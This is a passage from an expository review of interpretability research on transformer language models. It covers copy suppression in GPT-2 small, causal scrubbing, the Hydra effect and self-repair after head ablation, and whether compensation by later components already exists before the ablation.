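McDougall and colleagues also tested the account using the head's weights. They assumed that L10H7 attends to a single position holding information about only one token, and calculated what the head would add to every logit. For 84.70% of the tokens in the vocabulary, the attended token was among the ten whose logits fell most. Many of the exceptions were function words such as "of" and "the", which there is little reason to copy. The calculation also agreed fairly well with the head's behavior on real text, where a token that received more than 10% of the head's attention was among the ten most suppressed in 78.24% of cases.

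Another calculation examined where the head attends. It used the residual stream direction that corresponds to predicting a given token as the query, and every token in the vocabulary as a key. For 95.72% of tokens, the predicted token itself received the highest attention score. A head that only looked for earlier copies of the current token might produce a similar result, because GPT-2 small uses the same matrix to encode input tokens and score output tokens. McDougall and colleagues therefore repeated the calculation with the current token's encoding as the query, and the match was much weaker.

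Both calculations use idealised inputs. In a real run, the residual stream contains much more than one predicted token, and the head might do other things with the rest. Finding many examples of copy suppression does not show how much of the head's behaviour copy suppression accounts for.

### Deleting what the hypothesis leaves out

An ordinary ablation cannot measure how much of L10H7's effect comes from copy suppression, because it removes copy suppression along with everything else the head does. McDougall and colleagues instead removed everything except copy suppression and measured how much of the effect remained.

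The head's output is an attention-weighted sum of vectors from earlier positions and the current one, and McDougall and colleagues filtered this sum in two ways:

1. They kept the vectors from the 5% of source tokens that the model was already predicting most strongly, and replaced the other vectors with their averages.
2. From each vector they kept, they retained only the part that changes the logit of the token at that position, and only if it lowers that logit.

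In the "love and war" example, the ablation keeps only the part of the vector from "love" that lowers the logit of "love". It replaces the head's contributions from "fair" and "in" with averages that carry no information about the sentence.

They then compared the model's output probabilities with those of the intact model. The measure was the KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart. With D for the average divergence over OpenWebText, the share of the effect preserved is

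share = 1 − D(filtered output) / D(mean ablation of the head's direct effect)

If the mean ablation moved the probabilities by 0.10 and the filtered version moved them by 0.02, the share would be 80%. A hypothesis that missed everything important about the head would give a share near zero, because the filtered version would move the probabilities about as much as the mean ablation.

| What McDougall and colleagues kept | Share preserved |
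|---|---|
| Only vectors from strongly predicted tokens | 95.2% |
| Only the lowering of the attended token's logit | 81.1% |
| Both restrictions together | 76.9% |
| Attention recalculated from the predicted token's direction alone | 25% |
| The same, with related words and fitted corrections added | 61% |

When everything except the proposed function is removed, L10H7 keeps 76.9% of its effect on the output. Among the 1% of predictions that ablating the head changes most, the share rises to 88.1%. This is much stronger evidence about function than the ablation alone could give, because it shows that one specific behaviour is enough to reproduce most of the head's effect, while the ablation shows that the head has an effect.

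For comparison, McDougall and colleagues applied the same restrictions to other late heads, and for many of them more than half of the effect survived. L10H7 scored highest, but a head that does something else can evidently score about 50%. The support for copy suppression in particular therefore comes from how far L10H7 scored above those heads.

The share also depends on how one measures the effect. It is 82% based on the average change in loss, but 45% based on the absolute change, which counts improvements and deteriorations alike. McDougall and colleagues think the lower figure is due to the many predictions on which the head is of little use to the model. When the correct token has a very small probability, a change to that probability barely affects KL divergence but can alter the loss.

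The last two rows of the table concern how the head chooses where to attend. The main test keeps the real attention weights for tokens that pass the filter, so it does not check how the head computes them. When McDougall and colleagues recalculated the weights using only the part of the residual stream that predicts each token, three quarters of the effect disappeared. They recovered some of it by including related words, such as "prison" for "prisons", and by fitting two numbers for each token in the vocabulary. A hypothesis with that many fitted numbers is far less specific than the original.

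Some other information in the query evidently matters. McDougall and colleagues do not know what it represents, but they doubt that it reflects a separate task. In 39 of the 57 worst failures among 6,000 cases, the head attended most to a capitalised word, which suggests that their approximation missed names the head was suppressing. They can say fairly well what L10H7 does to a token it attends to, but not exactly when it will do so or how strongly.

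### Two routes to self-repair

Copy suppression also explains part of the self-repair on the name task. While the name movers are writing "Mary", the negative heads attend to "Mary" and lower its logit. Ablating the name movers leaves the negative heads with less to suppress. McDougall and colleagues checked this by replacing what the negative heads receive from the name movers with activations from sentences about unrelated people. The two negative heads then attended almost equally to "Mary" and to the first "John".

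To divide up the repair, they recorded each later component's direct contribution to the logit difference before and after ablating the name movers. A component's share is the increase in its contribution divided by the total increase. A head whose contribution moves from −2 to −1 therefore adds 1 to the repair, even though it still pushes towards the wrong name. By this measure, L10H7 and L11H10 account for 39% of the self-repair. This is compatible with the later zero-ablation measurements, in which about half of the compensation came from outside the eight backup heads.

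The backup heads respond in the opposite way. They attend less to "Mary" while the name movers are writing it, and they raise its logit when they do attend to it. After the ablation, they attend to "Mary" and copy it more. It is less clear what suppresses them in the intact model. McDougall and colleagues removed the "Mary" direction from the signal the name movers send to the backups' queries, and most of the backups wrote nearly the same output as before, so some other part of the name movers' output must control them.

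Ablating L10H7 leaves the copied token with a high logit, so L11H10 can attend to that token and suppress it instead. Ablating L10H7 alone can therefore understate how much the model relies on copy suppression.

### Causal scrubbing and the textbook account of induction

McDougall and colleagues designed their filters for a single mechanism. *Causal Scrubbing* (2022), published a year earlier by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gives a general procedure for testing claims about what parts of a network compute. The experimenter writes the hypothesis as a diagram of steps and matches each step to a part of the model. The diagram then determines which replacements should make no difference if the hypothesis is correct.

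Suppose a component is hypothesized to check whether the first number in the input is greater than 3. Its output on an input that starts with 5 should be interchangeable with its output on an input that starts with 8. Parts of the model that are irrelevant under the hypothesis can take their values from any input. The experimenter works backwards from the model's output, makes all the permitted replacements at once, and measures the model's performance. If the hypothesis is correct, performance should not change.

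The Redwood researchers tried this on the induction heads of a small model with two layers of eight heads each and no MLPs. Suppose a text contains "Dursley", which the model splits into "D", "urs" and "ley", and later reaches "Durs". On the textbook account, a previous-token head in the first layer has recorded at "ley" that "urs" came before it. At the second "urs", the induction head matches this record, attends to "ley" and copies it. Its query should therefore depend only on the current token, its key only on the previous-token head, and its value only on the token it copies.

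The researchers first ran a plain resample ablation on text positions where induction is often useful. This raised the loss from 0.160 to 0.213, so the induction heads matter there. The researchers then scored each hypothesis by the share of this increase it avoided, with 0% for the ablated model and 100% for the intact one.

| Hypothesis about the induction heads' inputs | Query | Key | Value | All three |
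|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Adds what other first-layer heads carry on average from the current or previous token | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Lets query and key use the last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Leaves the previous-token head and three heads that attend to repeated tokens unrestricted | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| Treats those three heads, in the query, as attending only to the current token | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |
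| Adds a rule for when the previous-token head attends elsewhere | 97% | 94% | 97% | 89% |

The textbook account recovers only 35% of the loss. Each of its three parts recovers more when tested separately, but the errors accumulate when all the replacements happen together. Ablation would not have revealed this shortfall, because it increases the loss by 0.053 whichever account of the heads is true.

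A higher score does not always mean a better explanation, since a hypothesis that left every input unrestricted would score 100% and explain nothing. The drop from 91% to 86% came from making the hypothesis more specific, and Redwood Research presents the 86% version as its main result.

Buck Shlegeris, who co-invented causal scrubbing, later described its core contribution as negative results about interpretability. He wrote that these results helped persuade the team to give up interpretability research, and that he doubts anyone will produce very faithful explanations of anything larger than toy models. Another researcher replied that the method had confirmed some explanations of tiny models, including one trained on modular arithmetic. L10H7 falls between these cases because it is a head in a real language model and its explanation is good but incomplete.

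### What a high score leaves open

Plain ablation tests whether a model needs a head. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) describes causal scrubbing as a test of whether the proposed parts are sufficient for the behaviour, and the filtered ablation of L10H7 similarly tests whether a proposed function is sufficient. A sufficiency test is closer to what a claim about function requires, but a false hypothesis can still pass it.

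One reason is that errors can cancel. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* gives an example where the right answer is 1 if two binary digits differ and 0 if they match. The model returns the first digit, so it is right half the time. The hypothesis, which is entirely wrong, is that only the second digit matters. Causal scrubbing therefore replaces the first digit at random, which makes some correct answers wrong and as many wrong answers correct. The model is still right half the time, so the hypothesis gets a perfect score. The post recommends looking at individual inputs as well as the average. The gap between 82% and 45% for L10H7 shows how much this can matter for a real head.

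Negative heads create a related problem, which Redwood Research illustrates with the name task. If a hypothesis describes the name movers but leaves out L10H7 and L11H10, scrubbing disables those two heads, which had been lowering the correct name's logit. The resulting rise in the logit can hide a drop caused by an error elsewhere in the hypothesis.

The data limit these tests too. If two features always occur together in the dataset, causal scrubbing cannot show which of them a head detects. It also cannot distinguish between two procedures that give the same results. For example, if the hypothesis is that one part of a model sorts the list, the hypothesis will pass whichever sorting method that part uses.

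A well-supported account of one head may not apply to a similar head in another model. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) describes small models in which one head copies tokens and another suppresses them, much as in GPT-2 small. In these small models, the two heads work in parallel, so the suppressing head cannot respond to the copying head's output, whereas L10H7 responds to earlier predictions.

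Replacing a head with a proposed function is also informative only if losing the head would have done damage. *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (2026) replaced the attention patterns of up to 30–40% of all heads with the output of short, readable programs, and the model could still answer questions. Because other heads can compensate so well, this result supports the programs only to the extent that ablating the same heads would have made the answers worse.

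## How far later layers make up for a lost head on ordinary text

Every sentence in the name task requires copying a name, and GPT-2 small has many heads that can do this, so the compensation for its lost name movers could be specific to that task. But McGrath and colleagues found the same effect on factual prompts, and Rushing and Nanda found it on ordinary text. Later layers often make up for part of a lost head's contribution, but the share varies so much across heads and tokens that researchers cannot correct an ablation result by a fixed factor.

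### The Hydra effect

McGrath and colleagues studied a 32-layer model with 7 billion parameters and the same design as DeepMind's Chinchilla. They used 1,209 prompts that stop just before a fact, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". On each prompt, they replaced the combined output of all the heads in an attention layer and tracked the logit of the token that the intact model ranked first.

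For most layers and prompts, the direct effect of ablating a layer was larger than the total effect. They had expected the total effect to be at least as large, because ablation removes what the layer writes to the model's output and should also make later layers that use the layer's output do worse.

To see what made up the difference, McGrath and colleagues compared each later layer's direct contribution before and after the ablation. In one example, they removed attention layer 18, and attention layer 20 then pushed the leading token up much more than before, while the other attention layers hardly changed. They called this compensation the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when it loses one.

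In the intact model, many late MLP layers lower the logit of the leading token, an effect McGrath and colleagues call erasure. When they removed an attention layer that raised this logit, the MLPs lowered it less, which also helped make up for the loss.

A toy model shows why the total effect cannot distinguish erasure from self-repair. One component writes x, which equals some input u in the intact model and 0 after ablation. A later component adds f, so the output is x + f. Under erasure, f is always −x, so the output is 0 with or without the ablation. Under self-repair, f is 0 while x is intact and u after the ablation, so the output is u in both cases. The total effect is zero under both responses, even though in the intact model the first component supplies the whole output under self-repair and has its contribution cancelled under erasure.

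Across all the prompts, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit when a middle layer was ablated. The loss and the response were most closely correlated at layer 23, where one explained 92% of the variance in the other. Later attention layers did more of the compensating when an early layer was ablated, but the MLPs did nearly all of it when layer 23 was ablated.

These figures describe recall of facts after an entire attention layer is removed, which is a much larger intervention than removing one head. They also don't show whether the layer that compensates restores only the token's logit or also supplies the information that other layers used to get from the removed layer.

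### A measure for single heads

Rushing and Nanda removed one head at a time and measured the effect on the Pile, the large and varied collection of text used to train the Pythia models. They ran a million tokens through the Pythia models and the two smaller GPT-2 models, and fewer through others such as Llama-7B. They used resample ablation, with replacement outputs from unrelated text, and define self-repair as

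self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

where Δlogit is the change in the correct token's logit and ΔDE is the change in the head's direct effect on that logit. The replacement output has almost no direct effect on the correct token, so ΔDE is roughly the original direct effect with its sign reversed. For their example of a head with a direct effect of 0.5, a fall of 0.2 in the logit gives −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Other outcomes for the same head would give these values:

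| Change in the logit | Self-repair | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0 | No net compensation |
| −0.2 | 0.3 | Partial compensation |
| 0 | 0.5 | Full compensation |
| +0.1 | 0.6 | Overcorrection |
| −0.8 | −0.3 | Later components do worse without the head |

Rushing and Nanda called the case in the last row "downstream breakage" and did not study it further. Because the measure is a net figure, breakage can also hide repair. If some later components make up 0.3 and others lose 0.3 because they depended on the head, the measured self-repair is zero.

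Most heads have a sizeable direct effect on only a few tokens. Rushing and Nanda therefore averaged each head's self-repair over the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was highest. On these tokens, many later-layer heads in every model family they tested showed positive self-repair.

This included heads in the last layer of Pythia-1B. Pythia models run attention and the MLP in parallel within each layer, so no head or MLP comes after the last attention heads. Only the final layer normalisation could compensate for their loss.

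### Repair through normalisation

Let S be the number by which the final layer normalisation divides the residual stream in the intact run, and S′ the number after the ablation. Both are proportional to the stream's length. For a head with nothing after it but this step, Rushing and Nanda derive

Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · ΔDE

The first term is how much the original logit grows when the model divides by a smaller number. The second is the loss of the head's direct effect, rescaled by the same ratio.

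Suppose the correct token has a logit of 15, the ratio S/S′ is 1.02, and the ablation removes a direct effect of 0.5. The first term is 0.02 × 15 = 0.30 and the second is 1.02 × (−0.5) = −0.51, so the logit falls by 0.21. Self-repair is 0.5 − 0.21 = 0.29, even though no other head or MLP has changed its output.

At a slightly larger ratio of 1.05, the two terms are 0.75 and −0.525, so the ablation raises the correct token's logit by 0.225. In this example, any ratio above about 1.034 makes a helpful head look harmful.

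Zero ablation is the most likely to produce such ratios, because it puts nothing in place of the output it removes. Zeroing one last-layer head of Pythia-160M shortened the residual stream by around 5%. Rushing and Nanda also found a last-layer head in that model whose zeroing could raise the correct token's logit even where the head had been pushing it up. They tested a third head, L11H2, on the tokens where its direct effect was highest. The divisor shrank on 91% of these tokens under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation. For one head in GPT-2 small, though, all three methods changed the divisor by similar amounts.

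Removing a head tends to shrink the residual stream because the head's output often points in a similar direction to the rest of the stream, especially when several components are predicting the same token. Replacing that output with the head's output on unrelated text doesn't restore the lost length, because the replacement rarely points that way.

Rescaling multiplies all the logits, measured from their average, by the same factor, so it keeps the tokens in the same order and widens the gap between two logits in proportion to the gap's size. A ratio of 1.02 adds 0.30 to a logit of 15, but only 0.07 to the average logit difference of 3.56 in the name task. Normalisation should therefore matter less in experiments that track a logit difference. Gong and colleagues found that GPT-2 small's backup name movers kept about 80% of their increase in importance when normalisation stayed fixed.

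Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect, averaged over many layers. They divided the repair by the direct effect for each token and limited the result to between 0 and 100%. Without that limit, a head with a direct effect of 0.05 and a normalisation repair of 0.3 would count as 600% repaired, and a few such tokens would dominate the average. They regard the figure as a rough indication. Elsewhere in the paper they describe the 30% as a share of all self-repair, which is different from what they calculated.

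In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) give a further indication of how much the final rescaling matters. They calculated each head's direct effect in GPT-2 small twice, first holding the divisor fixed and then recomputing it after subtracting the head's output. The two results differed by 49% of the average effect, but this figure ignores the direction of the difference, so it does not measure repair.

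Baroni and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-2 models to work without layer normalisation. In these, the two calculations agree exactly, so removing a head cannot trigger this kind of repair. The models still predicted ordinary text almost as well as before, with a loss at most 0.1 higher on a filtered version of the Pile. GPT-2 therefore hardly needs the rescaling to predict text, which fits the view that this part of self-repair is a side effect of the architecture.

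### Erasure neurons

An MLP layer has thousands of neurons, and each adds its own vector to the residual stream. Rushing and Nanda could therefore measure the direct effect of single neurons and trace the erasure that McGrath and colleagues had found in whole layers.

An erasure neuron produces repair in the same way as copy suppression in head L10H7. The neuron subtracts part of what an earlier head adds to the correct token's logit, so ablating that head also ends the subtraction. The neuron can follow the same rule before and after the ablation, and Ahmad and colleagues argue that such offsetting gives only the appearance of self-repair.

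Rushing and Nanda looked for these neurons by ablating L10H11, a head just before the last MLP layer in Pythia-160M. They picked the tokens on which that MLP layer repaired most and, for each token, the neuron that repaired most. This neuron usually lowered the correct token's logit in the intact model and lowered it less after the ablation. The MLP layer as a whole nearly always raised that logit, so measuring only the whole layer would not have revealed the erasure.

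A few neurons can account for much of the repair. When Rushing and Nanda ablated L30H8 in Llama-7B, the neuron that repaired most, out of 11,008 in the last MLP layer, restored 10% of the head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. Picking the neuron with the largest change for each token biases this figure upward. Other neurons changed in the opposite direction, so the top neurons' repairs can add up to more than the layer's total. Rushing and Nanda suspect that about 60% of the neurons barely changed and that the rest changed by small amounts that mostly cancelled out.

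The repairing neurons also differ from prompt to prompt. In the Pythia-160M experiment, no neuron was among the ten strongest repairers on more than 16% of the tokens examined. Researchers therefore cannot hold the same few neurons fixed in every experiment, as they could with the eight backup name movers.

### Variation between tokens and heads

Self-repair varies widely from token to token. Rushing and Nanda plotted four hand-picked heads of Pythia-410M on 5,000 tokens each. Two of them, L22H11 and L20H6, showed repair on average, but the compensation was negligible for some tokens. For others, it exceeded the head's whole direct effect, and the model predicted the token better without the head.

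For the other two heads, the direct effect hardly predicted the change in the logit. One of these, L20H14, has substantial direct effects, and Rushing and Nanda suggest that later components may compensate for it almost completely. McGrath and colleagues had seen similarly weak correlations for whole layers, possibly because removing a layer is a drastic change. The results for single heads make that explanation less likely.

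Rushing and Nanda found that, averaged over ordinary text, later components usually compensated only partly for an ablated head, so ablating it still caused a small, measurable loss. They reject any general rule such as "late heads are 70% repaired". Full compensation and overcorrection were common on individual tokens, so a test on a handful of similar prompts could easily suggest that a head has no effect.

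### Why trained models might do this

The Hydra effect is puzzling because nobody removes a model's layers in normal use, so the capacity to compensate looks like a waste of parameters. McGrath and colleagues found the effect in a model trained without dropout, so dropout, which Wang and colleagues had suggested as the cause, isn't necessary. Dropout might still add to the effect in models trained with it, such as GPT-2.

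In a related conjecture, McGrath and colleagues suggest that if training updates occasionally damage a component, the damage acts as a "natural dropout" and models that tolerate it have an advantage. They did not test this.

Rushing and Nanda first assumed that self-repair was purposeful. The normalisation result made them more cautious, because an ablation can put the model into internal states that no input would produce, and the compensation may be a by-product of how the model handles those states. They suspect that more cases of self-repair will turn out to be by-products.

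They also discuss the iterative inference hypothesis, which holds that the residual stream carries a draft of the final answer and each layer reduces the remaining error. Suppose several heads can copy a name, and an earlier component has signalled that a name needs copying. The first capable head copies it and signals that the job is done. If a researcher removes that head, the original signal remains, and a later head copies the name instead. On this account, self-repair results from how the model normally divides up work and needs no special training.

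Some of Rushing and Nanda's experiments support the hypothesis. They added the output of a head in GPT-2 medium, L21H1, back into the residual stream that the head reads. The more of the output they added, the more the head's direct effect fell, as one would expect if the output includes a signal that the head's task is complete. But other heads responded by writing more strongly, and some showed a mixture of both responses.

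Rushing and Nanda also gave the backup name movers the same residual stream input as the name movers, and the backups began to copy names. This suggests that both groups respond to the same signal. But the experiment amounts to zeroing every head and MLP between the two groups, so it may itself push the model off-distribution.

The same paper gives evidence against the hypothesis. Some tasks need a fixed sequence of different heads, such as the S-inhibition heads that prepare information for the name movers, and later layers cannot easily repeat such a sequence. Rushing and Nanda also note informally that previous-token and induction heads don't seem to be repaired. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) reports that ablating the five strongest induction heads removed between 3.6% and 63.7% of a model's gain from repeated text, with the smallest loss in GPT-2 large. Something evidently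 compensates for these heads in some models, but it could be other induction heads that were already active.

Self-repair is weak evidence for iterative inference, the hypothesis meant to explain it. *Is One Layer Enough?* (2026), a study of models for tabular data, lists self-repair among the evidence for this hypothesis. Anyone who accepts the hypothesis on that basis cannot also count self-repair as a successful prediction.

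Observations of intact models avoid this circularity. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared the outputs of neighbouring layers on about 100,000 tokens of ordinary text. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, each layer partly reversed the previous layer's output. The average cosine similarity between the two outputs was about −0.2, where 0 means unrelated directions and −1 means exact opposites.

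In another experiment, doubling how much of a layer's output reached the next layer made the next layer oppose that output more strongly. Removing the output could make the next layer write in the direction of what was missing, mostly in the earlier layers. A model whose layers routinely correct the previous layer's output would therefore show some self-repair without having learned to compensate for damage.

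This can't be the general explanation, because Patrawala and colleagues found no such reversal in GPT-2, which does show self-repair. Their experiments also cover whole layers and all directions in the residual stream, and do not measure how much of the correct token's logit the next layer restores. Normalisation and erasure are well-supported mechanisms of self-repair, but the evidence on why training produces the rest of it is only suggestive.

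### Larger and newer models

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, measured self-repair in six Pythia models of different sizes. They used the name task, so their results do not directly extend Rushing and Nanda's measurements on ordinary text. In each model, they zeroed or weakened heads that retrieve the correct name until the lost direct contribution to the logit difference was about 0.8. They then divided the repair among its sources:

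| Model | Direct contribution lost | Less copy suppression | Other heads | MLPs | Normalisation | Fall in logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.17 | −0.01 | 0.12 | −0.07 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.80 | −0.05 | 1.11 | −0.09 | 0.05 | −0.23 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.00 | 0.03 | −0.03 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.89 | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.48 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.83 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.56 |
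| Pythia-12B | 0.85 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.58 |

A negative value in the last column means the model preferred the correct name slightly more after the ablation. This happened in the three smaller models, where later layers more than made up for the loss. In the two largest models, they made up for only about a third of it.

Part of the reason is that the larger models have less copy suppression to release. In the intact 410M model, the copy-suppression heads lowered the logit difference by about 1.1, compared with 0.2 in the 12B model. But this doesn't explain the 1B and 1.4B models, where nearly all the repair came from other heads.

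The later heads in the largest model still respond to the damage. When Gupta and colleagues held the most responsive heads at their intact outputs, the logit difference fell by a further 0.30, although the net response of all the other heads had been only 0.07. Changes in opposite directions may cancel out in the net figure, but they have not yet tested this.

Self-repair on the name task also occurs outside the Pythia family. In GPT-2 XL, zeroing the ten strongest retrieval heads led to a repair of 0.97, and just over half of that came from other heads and MLPs. Llama 3.1 8B showed repair from the same sources. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) reports another kind of self-repair in Gemma-2, Llama-3.2 and Qwen-2.5, in which the attention scores that determine where heads attend compensate for one another.

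If the size trend also holds on ordinary text, ablations in larger models should understate heads' direct effects by less. The evidence for that is limited, because it comes from only one trained model of each size and all the prompts come from 30 templates.

### Reading a small ablation effect

If ablating a head changes the output little but the head's direct effect is large, the head does push the model towards the token, and changes later in the model have made up for its loss. Rushing and Nanda point out that the head's "true effect" is then unclear. The intact model uses the head to reach its answer, but it can reach nearly the same answer without it.

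They are fairly optimistic about using ablation to find circuits, because this only requires separating important heads from unimportant ones. A few heads are far more important than the rest, so they should still stand out even when later layers make up for much of their loss. Ablation can misrank heads whose direct effects are closer in size. For example, ablating a head with a direct effect of 0.5 and 70% repair lowers the logit by 0.15, while ablating a head with a direct effect of 0.2 and no repair lowers it by 0.2, so ablation would rank the second head higher.

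McGrath and colleagues add that more important components are more likely to be robust to ablation, so the error may be uneven across the ranking. They recommend examining how later layers change as well as measuring the total effect. Rushing and Nanda suggest keeping the model closer to its normal states by holding normalisation fixed, replacing a head's output only along selected paths, or avoiding zero ablation.

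Comparing direct and total effects does not help with heads that work through other heads, such as previous-token heads, because they have almost no direct effect to compare with the change in the logit.

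## Whether compensation begins with the ablation or was there before

Copy suppression and erasure neurons work against a head in the intact model and have less to oppose once it is ablated. The term "self-repair" is misleading for them because it suggests that later components start doing something new when a head is lost. In October 2026, Ahmad and colleagues extended this explanation to self-repair in general. They argue that the components that seem to compensate were already opposing the ablated one, and that the ablation only removes this opposition.

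Their measurements support this for many components but don't rule out backups that do almost nothing until another component is removed. At least one head in GPT-2 small behaves roughly that way.

### The dose scale

An ordinary ablation measures a model twice, once with a component and once without it. Two measurements cannot show whether a later component switches on after a certain amount of the earlier component's signal is removed or changes gradually, so Ahmad and colleagues vary how much of the signal they remove. They define a component's signal as the difference between its activations on two prompts that differ in one respect, such as a true statement and a false version of it.

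If the activation is a on the prompt under study and a′ on its partner, the dose of a replacement value v is

λ(v) = 2(m − v) / Δ, where m = (a + a′) / 2 and Δ = a′ − a

At a dose of +1, the component is unchanged. At 0, it is set halfway between its values on the two prompts, which removes the signal. At −1, it is set to its value on the other prompt, which reverses the signal. Doses outside this range exaggerate the difference between the prompts.

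Suppose the activation is 2 on the prompt and −1 on its partner. Then m is 0.5 and Δ is −3, and replacing the activation with zero gives a dose of 2 × 0.5 / (−3) = −0.33, which removes the signal and slightly reverses it. If the activations are 4 and 3, m is 3.5 and Δ is −1, so the same replacement gives a dose of −7, far beyond a full reversal. For the partner prompt, where the activation is 3, Δ changes sign and the dose is +7, so zeroing the component strengthens the signal instead of removing it.

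Mean ablation gives an average dose of 0 if the dataset contains both kinds of prompt equally often. The dose can still be far from 0 for a pair with a small difference, and the largest dose in the data had an absolute value of 5.1. Ahmad and colleagues measured the doses from mean ablation of two name movers in GPT-2 small and found that they fell outside the range from −1 to +1 for 40% of pairs with L9H6 and 8% with L9H9. Resample ablation within the same task gives a dose near +1 if the other prompt is of the same kind, which changes almost nothing, and near −1 if it is of the opposite kind.

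### Counterweights and relays

In their main experiment, Ahmad and colleagues asked four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Llama 3, Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral families, whether short factual statements were true. Each true statement had a false partner with the same subject and wording but a wrong attribute. For each model, they kept the 478 to 598 pairs in which it classified both statements correctly, and measured the gap between the average logits of the "true" and "false" tokens.

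In each model, much of the verdict depended on one or two MLP neurons. Reversing their signal removed 53% to 57% of the gap. These neurons are the "core", which the experimenters then set to different levels.

They next searched the weights for components that raise or lower the logits of words such as "true", "wrong" and "fake". They found 81 such "directions" downstream of the core. Most were single MLP neurons, and the rest were single output channels of attention heads or directions from a decomposition of a head's or an MLP's weights.

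To measure a direction's contribution, they set the core to a given dose on both prompts, replaced the direction's activation with its value on the partner prompt, and recorded how far the gap fell. A positive contribution supports the right verdict and a negative one opposes it. They then fitted a straight line:

contribution = own + γ · λ

Here "own" is what the direction contributes when the core carries no signal, and the slope γ is how much that contribution changes with the core's signal. A direction with a negative slope is a counterweight, because its contribution falls as the core's signal grows. One with a positive slope is a relay, because its contribution falls as the core's signal shrinks. Relays therefore produce what Rushing and Nanda called downstream breakage.

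In Qwen, the neuron L27.n13033 has an own contribution of −1.79 and a slope of −1.16, so the line predicts a contribution of −2.95 in the intact model and −1.79 once the core's signal is gone. A researcher who saw only the change would record 1.16 logits of compensation, although the neuron pushes against the right verdict throughout. Its measured contribution was still about −0.5 when the core's signal was fully reversed.

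Of the 81 directions, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero (52 counterweights and 16 relays). Seven of the other 13 had slopes indistinguishable from zero, and six narrowly missed the threshold. Ahmad and colleagues fitted the lines at doses of +1, 0 and −1, then ran the models at +0.5 and −0.5. The lines explained 65% to 91% of the variance at these new doses, depending on the model. Beyond −1, most responses level off instead of following the line.

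The weights partly predict how steep a slope is. The more closely a direction's input weights align with the vector that the core writes, the steeper its slope tends to be, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82 in the four models. But alignment doesn't predict the slope's sign, so it can't be used to distinguish a counterweight from a relay. Alignment also correlates with the size of a direction's contribution in the intact model about as strongly as it does with the steepness of the slope.

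### What a straight line rules out

If a component stayed at its resting level until the core had lost a certain amount of signal, and then switched on, it would produce a bend. The results therefore count against a sharp switch in most of these directions, but they are compatible with a gradual reaction to the loss.

Suppose a backup contributes 0 in the intact model, 0.3 when the core's signal is removed and 0.6 when it is reversed. These points lie on a line with an own contribution of 0.3 and a slope of −0.3, so the backup counts as a counterweight. Under the formula, its zero contribution in the intact model is 0.3 of support cancelled by 0.3 of opposition, but the measurements would be the same if the backup were inactive there. The Mistral neuron L24.n4907 is close to this case. Its fitted contribution, averaged over true and false statements, is almost zero in the intact model and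 0.19 when the core's signal is reversed.

The dispute is partly about words. Every component of a trained network follows the same rule before and after an ablation, because its weights don't change, so in that sense all compensation was there before. The substantive question is whether a component was pushing against the right answer in the intact model. This can be determined from the component's contribution at a dose of +1, but not from its slope. Ahmad and colleagues concede in an appendix that their results don't exclude "genuine gating", in which a component barely responds to the core in the intact model and becomes active only under ablation.

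The lines are also only approximate. A direction counts toward the 68 if its slope differs from zero, even if the line fits poorly. At the two new doses, joining the neighbouring measurements with straight lines gave about a quarter of the fitted line's squared error, and a quadratic curve gave about a sixth. Allowing for this small curvature typically changed the slopes by less than 3%. But almost any smooth response looks nearly straight over a short enough range, so a good fit between −1 and +1 is weak evidence for a special linear law.

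It is uncertain how far the result extends beyond this task. All the prompts ask for a true-or-false verdict, and the search selected components that write words about truth and falsity, so the ratio of 52 to 16 may not hold for components in general. Of the 68 directions, 49 are MLP neurons and 18 are parts of attention heads. The parts of heads have much smaller slopes on average, and none of the directions or cores is a whole head.

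### Ten heads in GPT-2 small

The evidence for whole heads comes from an appendix in which Ahmad and colleagues study GPT-2 small on the name task. They used 300 pairs of sentences with the two names swapped and treated the name movers L9H6 and L9H9 as the core. Of the ten heads they tested in layers 10 and 11, seven fit the line, and all seven are counterweights. L10H7, the copy-suppression head, has by far the steepest slope, at −0.89. The slopes of the other six (L11H2, L10H2, L11H6, L10H0, L11H9 and L10H10) lie between −0.13 and −0.02.

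L10H0 is a name mover, so a head can be a counterweight in this sense and still push towards the right name. The appendix lists L11H6 as a backup name mover, although it is not one of the eight that Wang and colleagues identified.

The other three heads behaved in two different ways:

- L10H1 and L10H6, both backup name movers, had flat lines. Their slopes were within two standard errors of zero, so the experiment found no response to the core.
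- L11H10, the second negative name mover, had a curved response that fell and then rose. When the experimenters added L10H7 to the core and controlled its dose too, the curve became nearly straight.

The explanation for L11H10 is plausible, since L10H7 had been absorbing much of its response to the core. But controlling L10H7 also changed L11H10's slope from −0.07 to −0.27, so the slope relating one head to another depends on which other heads are free to respond. The count of seven also depends on the analysis, since all ten heads pass under the measure of contributions that the experimenters used for the four larger models.

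The name movers seem to affect where these later heads attend. Across the ten heads, slopes were steeper where the name movers' output aligned with a head's query weights (rank correlation 0.82), but the key and value weights showed no such relationship. This result fits copy suppression and iterative inference, in which an earlier head signals that the name has been copied, equally well.

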